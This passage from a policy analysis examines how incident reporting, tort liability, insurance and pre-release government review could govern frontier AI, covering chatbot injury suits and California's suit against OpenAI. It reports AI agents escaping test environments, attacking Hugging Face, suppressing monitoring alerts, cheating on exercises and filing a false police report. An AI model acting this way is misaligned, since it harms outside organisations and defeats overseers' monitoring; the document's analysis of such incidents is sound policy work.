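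The companies' complaint about a patchwork is partly justified. From January, a developer that discovers an incident may have to work out three American definitions of an incident and several deadlines while still trying to stop the damage. But the three state laws have similar thresholds and ask for similar documents, and a company that meets New York's deadlines would also meet California's. The burden would be more serious if dozens of states wrote laws that differed in substance.

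### What reporting adds to testing

Federal review is tied to a release, whereas reporting continues all year and covers models that a company never intends to sell. The state can learn from a quarterly summary that a developer has started letting a model run experiments on its own successors, which a tester who sees only the finished product might never find out. Reports can also reveal what happens over months of real use, while a test only simulates use for a few weeks.

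*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws. Governments may entrench bad rules if they act too early or leave people exposed if they wait, so the law leaves companies to manage the risks but makes them disclose what they do. On this view, even SB 53's failure has been of some use, because the July attack showed legislators exactly where the definition was too narrow. Verification is still the weak part, since the state gets summaries without the underlying data.

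A report also does not stop anything by itself. SB 53 requires the emergency office to review incident reports and lets it share them with the governor, the legislature, federal agencies and other state bodies, but does not let it suspend a model or order a repair. A report's value therefore depends on whether someone who receives it has the power to act on it and is willing to do so. In the EU, the institution that receives the report can also demand access to the model and restrict it. In California, a report could lead to a lawsuit or to a call to federal officials, and BIS might then act under export law.

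### Incidents that nobody reports

A developer can only report what it notices. OpenAI says it learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face only when the company contacted it, and Bonta's complaint cites this as evidence of poor monitoring. Because California's 15-day deadline starts at discovery, a company that monitors its models closely will have more to report than one that doesn't. New York's reasonable-belief rule helps only if someone has seen the warning signs. OpenAI's proposal to make monitoring compulsory addresses the problem more directly, because companies could no longer avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them.

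Companies may also fail to report what they do know. The FBI was able to measure this problem in cybersecurity after it secretly got into the network of Hive, a criminal group that locked organisations' files and demanded ransom, in 2022. For seven months its agents could see whom the group was attacking, and FBI director Christopher Wray later said that only about 20% of the victims had reported the problem to law enforcement. Many of them had no legal duty to report, and a duty with penalties should raise the share. But the FBI could calculate the figure only because it had the criminals' own records. No government has a comparable view inside AI companies, so if it receives few reports, it can't tell whether there were few incidents or companies didn't report them. KQED made the same point in July, when only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that models had escaped from a test environment.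 Meta has since disclosed incidents too.

Current laws rely mainly on whistleblowers to reveal incidents that companies don't report, and audits are becoming another remedy. California passed two laws in September that set standards for independent AI auditors and create a public register of them, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The laws do not yet require frontier developers to hire an auditor. An auditor who reads a company's incident logs could find incidents that the company chose not to report and that state officials would not see through the reporting portal.

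### Too many reports, and too much secrecy

A wide definition and a short deadline can produce more reports than an agency can use. When the EU's data protection law introduced a 72-hour deadline for reporting breaches in 2018, the British regulator received about 500 calls a week on its reporting line. Roughly a third concerned incidents that did not need reporting, because companies preferred to be safe. AI agents try forbidden shortcuts so often in tests that a duty to report every attempt would make the few that matter hard to find. California still has to decide how to sort incoming reports, which *Trust but Verify* lists among the state's main remaining choices. One sensible dividing line would be whether the model reached a system outside the company or disabled the company's own monitoring. That would have covered the attack on Hugging Face without including every agent that cheated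 on an exercise.

Early reports are also less accurate. After 48 hours, a company may know that an agent escaped but not how it escaped or what it took. SB 53 lets developers amend a report later, but the EU's code requires them to update it, and that requirement suits a short deadline better.

It is harder to decide how much of the reporting should be confidential. California exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblower reports from its public records law. Even the versions sent to legislators and the governor may have trade secrets removed, according to CalMatters (2025). Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of how a model broke out of its test environment could help someone else do the same, and companies will write more candidly if rivals can't read their reports. But secrecy also means that researchers and other developers learn nothing from an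 accident unless the company publishes its own account.

Aviation has partly solved the problem of getting people to report their own mistakes. American pilots can report theirs confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them. NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. Its anonymity and its protection from penalties would be difficult to copy for AI. Removing names protects pilots because there are hundreds of thousands of them, but a reader could probably guess which of half a dozen AI companies had an incident. SB 53 also offers companies no protection for reporting candidly. The emergency office can pass a report to other state agencies, and the attorney general who enforces the law also sues AI companies, so a careful company lawyer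 will disclose little in the "short and plain statement".

States could at least share the reports they receive. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel for confidential AI reports. This would suit New York, whose AI office is already part of its financial regulator. Officials could then notice when two companies had reported the same kind of failure to different states, which is hard to do now.

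## Liability for harm

Company lawyers keep incident reports short partly because an injured person might use them in court. Liability gives officials no power to inspect a model or stop its release, so how well liability prevents harm depends on how much a developer expects an accident to cost.

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of causing $40 billion of harm after its release. The expected harm, which is the probability multiplied by the loss, is $2 billion. The developer could spend $0.6 billion on stronger safeguards and a later launch, which would cut the probability to 1% and the expected harm to $0.4 billion. Society gains $1.6 billion from the precaution, or $1 billion after subtracting its cost. If the developer has to pay for all the harm, its expected bill falls by the same $1.6 billion, so it takes the precaution to save money, even if nobody in government knows the precaution exists.

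Liability encourages the precaution only if the developer believes the risk estimates. Managers who think the precaution would cut the risk from 0.5% to 0.1% expect to save only $0.16 billion and will launch without it. The incentive also shrinks if valid claims fail in court or the developer can't pay them.

### Negligence, defects and strict liability

In the United States, liability for harm falls mostly under tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as injuring someone through carelessness. State courts hear most tort cases, and the rules vary from state to state. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls tort liability the current default way of governing frontier AI in the country, because it almost certainly applies to some harms already.

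Under negligence, a company must pay for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care. Judge Learned Hand gave a formula for this in a 1947 case, under which a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. Skipping the $0.6 billion precaution would be negligent by that test. A developer that took it would owe nothing, even if the remaining 1% chance of harm came true.

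Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. American courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. If they applied it to AI, the developer would have to count the remaining $0.4 billion of expected harm as a cost of the release, and might drop a model worth less than that.

Product liability applies to companies that make or sell defective products. A product can be defective because of its design or a missing warning, even when every copy works as the maker intended. Lawyers often call this strict liability because the claimant need not show that anyone was careless. For design defects, though, many courts ask whether a safer alternative was available at reasonable cost, which is close to asking whether the maker was negligent. Other courts ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary customer would expect. The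 parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, argue that it did not meet this second standard, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

### What a claimant must show

| Element | What the claimant must show | Why AI makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | The developer owed care to people in the claimant's position | The victim may never have used the model, and the person who did may have committed a crime |
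| Breach or defect | The developer was careless, or the product was unsafe | There is little agreement on how safe a model should be, and courts have usually treated software as a service |
| Causation | The harm would not have happened otherwise, and the link is not too remote | An attacker may use several models, or one that leaves no records |
| Damage | The claimant suffered a loss that the law compensates | Near misses and purely financial losses often don't count |

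A claimant under strict liability does not have to prove carelessness but still has to prove causation, which may be the hardest element in a hacking case. If someone breaks into a hospital's network with help from an open-weight model on a home computer, no company has a log of the conversation, so the hospital may never find out which model was involved. Even if a log exists, the developer can argue that the attacker would have got the same help from another model, much as Anthropic did in the dispute over Fable 5.

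A product liability claim can also fail because of the type of harm. A federal court in New York dismissed addiction claims against the gambling company DraftKings in December 2025 because the state's product liability law requires a physical injury, as Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* explains. A company whose staff spent a month repairing servers after an AI attack might lose a product liability claim for the same reason, though it could try other kinds of claim.

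### Companies that cannot pay

In 1986, Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed what he called the judgment-proof problem. A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay the full damages a court could award. Since it can't lose more than it has, it treats a very large accident as if it were a smaller one.

A developer that can pay at most $10 billion has an expected liability of $0.5 billion (5% of $10 billion) without the precaution and $0.1 billion (1%) with it. The precaution saves the developer $0.4 billion but costs $0.6 billion, so the developer skips it, although society would have gained $1.6 billion.

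The precaution costs $0.6 billion and cuts the probability by four percentage points, so it saves the developer money only if the developer has more than $15 billion in assets, 4% of which is $0.6 billion. If half of all valid claims fail, perhaps because nobody can prove causation, the saving halves and the developer needs more than $30 billion.

Shavell found that negligence can work better than strict liability for a company with limited assets. Under negligence, a developer that takes the precaution owes nothing, even if the remaining 1% chance of harm occurs. Its expected saving is then 5% of its assets instead of 4%, so $12 billion in assets is enough to make the precaution worthwhile. This advantage disappears if the court cannot tell whether the developer took reasonable care.

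The largest developers are well above all these thresholds. Google and Meta each make more than $30 billion a year in profit. According to an August study cited in the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), AI companies in California had attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. Much of that money is probably committed to chips and data centres, but both companies could still pay far more than a start-up with a similar model.

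Even these companies could not pay for the damage from larger disasters. If the same precaution cut the risk of a $2 trillion disaster from 5% to 1%, it would reduce society's expected losses by $80 billion. A developer with $200 billion would reduce its own expected losses by only $8 billion, so it would not spend $10 billion on the precaution. If a disaster killed the people who could sue, or destroyed the courts, liability would provide no incentive to prevent it.

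### Punitive damages and insurance

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a January 2024 paper by the law professor Gabriel Weil, proposes making developers pay for AI catastrophes before they happen. Courts can sometimes award punitive damages, which exceed the claimant's loss and normally punish malicious or reckless behaviour. Weil would let courts award them after a small accident that could have been a catastrophe, without proof of malice.

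For example, suppose a flaw has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, almost none of which the developer could pay. The expected harm is $1 billion. The same flaw has a 10% chance of causing a minor accident first. If the court adds $10 billion to the damages for the minor accident, the developer's expected bill rises by 10% of $10 billion, or $1 billion. The developer then has about as much reason to fix the flaw as if it could pay for the catastrophe.

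The calculation needs a probability for something that has never happened, and the two sides' experts would probably disagree by a factor of a hundred or more. American constitutional law is another obstacle, because the Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and under this proposal a $100 million accident would lead to an award of 100 times that amount. The proposal also fails if no smaller accident precedes the catastrophe, and it gives developers one more reason to hide small accidents. Legislators could remove some of these obstacles, but they could not make the probability easier to estimate.

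Insurance can make up for a company's lack of assets, but a judgment-proof company won't buy enough of it. The developer with $10 billion would have to pay about $2 billion for a policy covering the whole $40 billion, to avoid an expected loss of only $0.5 billion. If the law made the policy compulsory, the premium would be about $2 billion without the precaution and $0.4 billion with it, ignoring the insurer's costs and profit. It would then be worth spending $0.6 billion on the precaution to save $1.6 billion on the premium. But an insurer that can't tell whether the developer has taken the precaution will charge the same premium either way, which removes the incentive. An insurer therefore needs much of the access that government testers have.

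Existing insurance policies already cover some of the risk. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that insurance brokers generally expect these policies to cover most or all of the AI losses seen so far. Those losses are small compared with a $40 billion disaster, and they give insurers little evidence for pricing cover against one.

Nuclear power offers a precedent for insuring very large losses. Under a 1957 US law, each reactor operator buys about $500 million of insurance, and if an accident costs more, all operators contribute to a pool of roughly $16 billion. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a similar scheme for frontier AI. Developers would have to carry insurance and would be strictly liable for defined catastrophes, up to a cap well above what they could be expected to pay themselves. Victims could sue only the developer, which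 would reduce litigation and keep premiums affordable.

Capping a developer's liability makes the risk insurable, but the developer pays nothing for harm above the cap. Making the developer liable for every claim also gives customers less reason to be careful when they connect a model to critical equipment such as a power station. Only a few frontier developers could contribute to a shared pool for paying claims, compared with more than 90 reactors in the American nuclear pool.

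### The chatbot injury cases

Most lawsuits over harm from AI models concern chatbot conversations, not the kind of disasters that government testers look for. But they raise legal questions that would also matter after a disaster, such as whether a model is a product and whether its developer is liable for what a user does.

| Case | Harm alleged | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
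| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Suicide of a 14-year-old boy | Settled after a judge allowed the main claims to go ahead |
| ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, including *Raine* | Suicides, delusions and other harm | 33 coordinated cases in San Francisco; no verdict |
| *Lyons v. OpenAI* | A man killed his mother and himself | A federal judge refused to dismiss or pause the case |
| Tumbler Ridge cases | Mass shooting in Canada | OpenAI has asked for dismissal; the judge has ordered the release of chat records |
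| Florida State University cases | Mass shooting in 2025 | OpenAI has asked for dismissal of the amended claims |

The first important ruling came in *Garcia*. Character Technologies argued that its chatbot was software and so could not be a defective product, but a federal judge in Florida rejected its motion to dismiss on 21 May 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (2025) explains that the judge treated the app as a product where the alleged defect lay in its design. Mondaq's article says that the question remained open. At that stage, a judge decides only whether the claim could succeed if the claimant's facts are true, so the family's win was provisional. Law360's *P.J. v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* records that Character Technologies and its co-defendant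 Google agreed in January 2026 to settle this and similar suits, so no jury decided the matter.

The largest group of cases is in California's state courts. In February 2026 a judge in San Francisco coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI so that one judge manages them all. By December there were 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The families allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. In *Raine*, OpenAI mainly disputes causation. It says that the boy had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT and that the chatbot told him to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)). A jury may accept both claims and still find that the chatbot made things worse.

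*Lyons* and one of the California cases arose from the same deaths. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in August 2025, allegedly after ChatGPT confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. His estate sued in federal court and hers in state court. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg let both cases continue because a design that led to his suicide might not have led to her death, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. This procedural ruling did not decide whether OpenAI was at fault. Adams took no part in the conversations, and most victims of an AI-assisted attack wouldn't either, so her estate's case may be the better guide to a developer's duties after a disaster.

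The Tumbler Ridge cases concern what a developer must do once it knows that a user may be dangerous. In February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school. OpenAI had closed Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over conversations about violence but did not tell the police. The claimants say that two employees had seen a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply to the 41 suits. The company argues that the account did not meet its threshold for calling the police, that it has no duty like a psychotherapist's to protect third parties, that ChatGPT is a service, and that the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's conversations. It also says that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the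 school.

Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's bid to keep the chat records in these cases secret and ordered their release on 8 December, with limited redactions such as instructions for making weapons, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*. The records contain more than 29,000 messages. A lawsuit can therefore make public a company's dealings with one dangerous user in far more detail than an incident report would. On 17 December the judge will hear OpenAI's request to move the cases to British Columbia.

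OpenAI makes similar arguments about the shooting at Florida State University. It says it could not have known what the gunman planned (Curley (2026), in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*), and that it is not liable when a criminal uses factual information (Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). If the courts agree, victims of a cyberattack would also struggle to hold a developer liable, since a hacker's decision to attack also comes between the model and the harm. Victims would have a better case against a developer whose own agents had attacked without human instruction.

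Rulings on social media point the other way. On 9 June 2026 a California judge upheld a jury's verdict against Meta and YouTube for harming a child, on the ground that the platforms' design caused the harm. The judge rejected defences based on free speech and on Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*. Section 230 should help AI companies even less, because a chatbot writes its own answers. Meta expects to win on appeal, so the distinction between design and content may not last.

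### California's suit against OpenAI

States have also sued OpenAI over chatbots. Florida sued first, on 1 June 2026, with claims that include negligence and strict liability, and it wants Sam Altman to pay personally. Eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares these suits with the states' earlier claims against Meta.

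California's suit of 16 November is different because it concerns the development and testing of models. Attorney General Bonta says the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. The complaint alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's computers.

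The suit makes two claims. The first, under the Unfair Competition Law, is that OpenAI misled the public about its safety measures and allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second is that unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) lists the remedies that the state wants:

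- a court order to change how OpenAI works, which Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) says would include monitoring systems and secure test environments
- the return of money or property that OpenAI gained through unfair competition
- the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct
- penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant

The penalties could be trivial. They would come to $400,000 if a court counted each of the 80 reported losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants. A court could also count every customer who relied on a misleading statement, which would make the total far higher. Profits would be hard to calculate, because nobody bought the experimental models. The court order probably matters most to the state. It would work much like a regulation, and a judge could impose it before anyone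 suffers a serious injury.

CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports that the company had published. Pointing to the same problem at other labs is a weak defence if the whole industry is careless, because American courts have long held that an industry's usual practice can itself be negligent. It is a better argument for applying any new requirements to everyone. No court has ruled on either claim.

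Four advocacy groups had made the wider argument a few days earlier. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) is against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. It cites incidents such as an agent's false report to the Philadelphia police, and asks for a court order instead of damages. Unlike the attorney general, private claimants under this law must show that they lost money or property, so the groups may struggle to keep their case in court.

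### European product liability

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, defines software, including AI systems, as a product. American courts have not settled whether software is one. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so older models stay under the 1985 rules unless a later change is large enough to make them new products. Free and open-source software is exempt if its supplier offers it outside a commercial activity.

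Liability under the directive does not depend on fault. The claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but a judge can order the company to disclose evidence. If it refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. This would help claimants in a case about a neural network whose behaviour nobody can fully explain.

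A developer can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may limit this defence. The developer generally remains responsible for defects that its later updates introduce.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. Only individuals can claim, so Hugging Face could not use it to recover the cost of an attack on its servers, and neither could a bank or a power company. The directive therefore suits injuries caused by chatbots much better than a large cyberattack, where businesses would bear most of the first losses.

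A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have filled part of this gap. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022 for claims that do depend on fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A business harmed by a careless developer therefore has to rely on national law, which differs across the EU's 27 member states.

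### Test results as evidence

Government testing can help either side in a lawsuit. Suppose testers tell a developer that a model will help users break into hospital networks, and the developer releases it the next day without a fix. If an attacker then uses the model that way, the testers' message would show that the developer knew about the danger, which makes negligence or a failure to warn much easier to prove. It could also justify punitive damages, because ignoring a specific warning looks reckless.

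Florida's suit already relies on internal and external warnings that the state's attorney general says OpenAI ignored (Fortune, 2026). But claimants may have trouble obtaining a government warning. CAISI has stopped publishing its reports, and a claimant could not normally get the NSA's classified findings. A court could order the developer to hand over its unclassified correspondence with testers, but the claimant's lawyers would first have to suspect that a warning exists.

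A developer might avoid tests so that there is no warning to find. That is risky because negligence law also covers dangers that a reasonable company would have discovered. As testing by CAISI and UK AISI becomes normal, a jury may well ask why a developer refused it.

When testers find nothing serious, the developer will offer the result as evidence of reasonable care. This evidence has some value, especially if the testers were skilled and had full access. But the claimant can reply that testers sometimes miss a weakness, as they did with Fable 5's safeguards, or that the developer has changed the model since the test.

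Passing a voluntary CAISI test would not block a lawsuit, because the test sets no binding requirements. The Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that federal approval of certain high-risk medical devices prevents many claims under state law, because that approval process does set binding requirements. An approval law for AI could have the same effect unless Congress wrote in an exception, so victims might lose some of their right to sue in return for stricter control before release.

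### Arguments over safe harbours

A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from some claims if it meets certain conditions. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes that the government authorise private bodies to certify developers. Certification would be optional and would protect developers from tort claims over their customers' misuse of their models. Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a narrower safe harbour in 2025. Her bill would protect developers from some claims over AI tools used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers, if the developers published key information about their models.

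Supporters think a safe harbour would persuade developers to accept testing and talk openly about what it finds. At present, what developers disclose can be used against them. According to the Associated Press, Bonta's complaint quotes OpenAI's own disclosures, including an October report that its agents could suppress monitoring alerts. A safe harbour would also replace a jury's verdict after the event with a standard that developers can read beforehand. This would help smaller companies in particular, because insurers could price their risk more easily.

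The protection also removes a developer's reason to do more than the standard requires. Suppose the $0.6 billion precaution earns a developer a certificate, and another $0.1 billion would cut the remaining risk from 1% to 0.5%. The extra precaution would save society $0.2 billion in expected harm, but a fully protected developer would save nothing by taking it, and so would not. Standards for AI also go out of date quickly, and private certifiers that compete for customers may be tempted to make theirs easy to meet. When a certified model causes harm, the victims bear the loss unless the law provides a fund to pay them.

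The case for a broad safe harbour is weak while tests remain so unreliable. A partial one is easier to defend, in which certification could create a presumption of reasonable care that a claimant could overturn with evidence that the developer knew of a danger or had changed the model since the test. American evidence rules already bar claimants from using repairs made after an accident as proof of fault, so that companies are not afraid to make them. Congress could also give developers similar protection for weaknesses they report to government testers and fix before release, while leaving them fully liable for any they report but do not fix.

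## The same risk under each instrument

A government can let victims sue after harm occurs, or it can set safety rules beforehand. The economist Steven Shavell compared these approaches in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983). He found that the better choice depends on whether officials or companies know more about the risk, whether companies can pay for the harm they cause, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

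### Shavell's conditions applied to AI

In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell uses the example of someone cutting down a tree in the garden to show where liability works well. That person knows better than any official whether the tree might hit the neighbour's garage, can usually pay for the garage and cannot easily hide what happened. His examples at the other extreme are nuclear accidents and asbestos, which can cause losses far beyond a company's assets or illnesses that victims cannot trace to a source.

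The developer of a frontier AI model knows how it trained the model, how its staff use it and where the safeguards are weak. The government knows how weapons work and what foreign hackers are trying to do, and much of this is secret. Shavell's companion paper covers a similar case, in which officials know of a danger that companies underestimate but cannot easily explain it to them. Regulation has an advantage in that case. But officials are poorly placed to write detailed rules for a filter that the developer redesigns every month.

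Two other conditions favour regulation when the possible harm is very large. No developer could pay for a $2 trillion disaster, and an attacker who uses an open-weight model at home may leave no record that links the harm to its developer. Insurance doesn't solve the problem of tracing harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out that insurance depends on tort law, so it also works poorly for harms that are widely spread, slow to appear or hard to trace.

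Shavell argues that liability costs less to run than regulation, because courts act only after an accident, while a regulator must check everyone. This saving matters little with about five frontier developers, but would matter more if thousands of small companies had to submit their models. The UK AI Security Institute's entire budget of £66 million a year is small compared with the $2 billion of expected harm from a single dangerous release in the example.

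The chatbot injury cases come closer to meeting these conditions. The family knows which product was involved, and the company has the conversation logs and can afford the damages. Liability therefore suits many of the injuries now in court much better than it suits the disasters that government testers look for.

### Why the two can work better together

Shavell's companion paper gives a numerical example with companies that could each cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. Each company knows its own figure, but the regulator knows only the range and has to set one standard for all of them. The best standard requires every company to spend $86.12 on care, which is too much for those that could cause less than $55,000 of harm and too little for the rest.

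Liability alone works better than this standard if companies have $70,000 in assets and a 65% chance of facing a lawsuit, but the standard works better if they have $60,000 and a 50% chance. In the first case, using both is best, and the standard can then fall to $76 because the threat of a lawsuit makes the more dangerous companies spend more than the minimum. In the second case, the threat is too weak to do this, so adding liability has no benefit and the standard stays at $86.12.

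This suggests that AI safety rules can be fairly light where lawsuits are a serious threat, but that preventing catastrophes that would bankrupt the developer depends almost entirely on those rules.

Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found another reason to combine the two. It applies even to a company that can pay in full and is certain to face a claim, because such a company still does not know how much care a court will demand. In the working-paper version, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) show that the company takes too little care if

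C′(x\*) × [1 − R(x\*)] > A(x\*) × q(x\*)

Here x\* is the level of care that is best for society, C′ is the cost of a little more care, R is the probability that a court would find the company's care inadequate, A is the expected harm, and q is how fast R falls as care increases.

For example, suppose a developer at this level still has $400 million of expected harm and a 50% chance of losing in court. Another $1 million of care would avert $1 million of harm, but the developer expects to pay for only half of that harm, so it saves $0.5 million. It will spend the money only if the extra care also cuts its chance of losing by at least 0.125 percentage points, which is worth another $0.5 million. When nobody knows what courts will demand, an extra million hardly changes the odds, so the developer spends too little. If the legal standard is fairly clear, a little more care can remove most of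 the risk of losing, and developers may even spend too much.

A minimum safety standard therefore helps when uncertainty makes companies careless, but does harm when they are already overcautious. Kolstad and colleagues recommend setting it below the ideal level of care, since liability will push companies above it. They cite genetic engineering, then new, as a case of great legal uncertainty. Frontier AI is probably another, because courts have barely begun to decide how safe a model must be.

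In a comment on the 1990 article, Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) showed that the argument needs one more premise, though a mild one. Kolstad and colleagues assume regulators never make mistakes in setting or enforcing the standard, which is a bigger limitation for AI.

### Recent comparisons for AI

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) concentrates on disagreement about the risk. In its model, developers are more optimistic than society, and officials cannot observe how optimistic each developer is. Making developers pay for harm has little effect on an optimist, who expects to pay almost nothing. The best policy in the model is to require a limited release when the risk is uncertain, then use what it reveals to approve a wider release or order the developer to withdraw the product. This works even if the developer could not pay for the harm. The paper compares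 the limited release to Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions. An earlier version, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), found that neither approval nor compulsory testing was enough, but that testing combined with liability came close to the best result when tests were cheap. The 2026 model also assumes that the regulator acts in society's interest. Nobody can reverse the release of an open-weight model, so the regulator loses the second step and has to allow or forbid the release at the start.

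Liability can also stop useful products. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Loseto, Henry and Ottaviani, 2022) concludes that the law should shield activities from liability when they bring large benefits to people other than the company. Suppose a model would earn its developer $1 billion, save hospitals and banks $3 billion by finding flaws in their software, and cause $2 billion of expected harm. Releasing it would benefit society by $2 billion overall, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would expect to lose $1 billion, so it would not release the model. A negligence rule may avoid this if the court counts the savings to hospitals and banks when it decides whether the release was reasonable.

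Law professors disagree about which approach should lead. In Lawfare, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung explored using tort law to reduce risks while the United States lacks adequate regulation. Weil, who proposed the punitive damages for near-catastrophes, replied that liability should have a larger role because it addresses the central problem, that developers do not bear the risks they create.

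In 2024, Ramakrishnan argued in *The Wall Street Journal* that rules might be premature and that tort law was the best way to regulate AI. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he still prefers negligence to strict liability for claims that reach court, but he now considers it urgent to regulate AI before it causes harm, because dangerous abilities are emerging.

### What a review would do to the example

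Government testers make mistakes, and a simple calculation shows how much those mistakes matter. In 1,000 releases like the one in the liability example, each with a 5% chance of causing $40 billion of harm, on average 50 of the models are dangerous and 950 are safe. The expected loss is $2 billion per release.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a review catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. It flags 40 dangerous models and 95 safe ones, or 13.5% of all releases. Only about 30% of the flagged models are dangerous.

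If developers fix every dangerous model that the review flags, the review averts $1.6 billion of the $2 billion expected loss. If they act on half the flags, it averts $0.8 billion. If acting on a flag causes a delay that costs $0.5 billion, acting on every flag costs an average of only about $0.07 billion per release, because most models get no flag.

These error rates are invented. The companies' accounts of government testing list the flaws that testers found, which doesn't show how many they missed. A developer could estimate the share that testers miss by planting known flaws in a model and counting how many they find.

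Changing the numbers shows which conclusions are reliable:

- **Weaker tests.** A review that catches only 20% of dangerous models still averts $0.4 billion if developers act on every flag, several times the cost of the delays.
- **Costlier delays.** With the original error rates, a delay could cost almost $12 billion per flagged release before the review did more harm than good.
- **A wait for every model.** If the review itself holds up each release at a cost of $0.5 billion, the net benefit falls to about $1 billion, or less than $0.3 billion if developers act on only half of the flags.
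- **Rarer danger.** If only one model in 1,000 is dangerous, the review averts $32 million of harm per release and causes about $50 million of delay. It stops being worthwhile when fewer than about one model in 630 is dangerous.

The case for review therefore holds even when the tests are quite bad, but not when the danger is low. That is a reason to review only the most capable models.

The developer's response matters as much as the accuracy of the test. A review that catches 80% of dangerous models and leads developers to fix half of those prevents as much harm as one that catches 40% and leads developers to fix them all. Better tests add little if developers are allowed to ignore the results and often do.

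Liability affects how developers respond to a flag. A developer that can pay $10 billion and accepts the 30% chance that a flagged model is dangerous expects to lose about $3 billion in court if it ignores the flag, so it has good reason to accept a $0.5 billion delay. But if its managers believe that only 0.5% of such models are dangerous to begin with, they will put the chance of danger after a flag at about 4%. They will then expect to pay $0.39 billion, which is less than the delay would cost, and release the model. Guerreiro and colleagues worry about this kind of optimistic developer, whose decision would change under a legal duty to fix the problem.

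Stronger evidence might also change it. A working attack, like the one CAISI built against ChatGPT Agent, is much harder to dismiss as a false alarm than a bad score.

A model that passes the review can still be dangerous. Of the 865 models that get no flag, 10 are dangerous, so each has a 1.2% chance of causing the disaster and an expected loss of about $0.46 billion. The developer's own precautions may therefore still be worthwhile. If developers act on only half of the flags, the $0.6 billion precaution from the liability example would avert a further $0.96 billion.

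### The other instruments and the same risk

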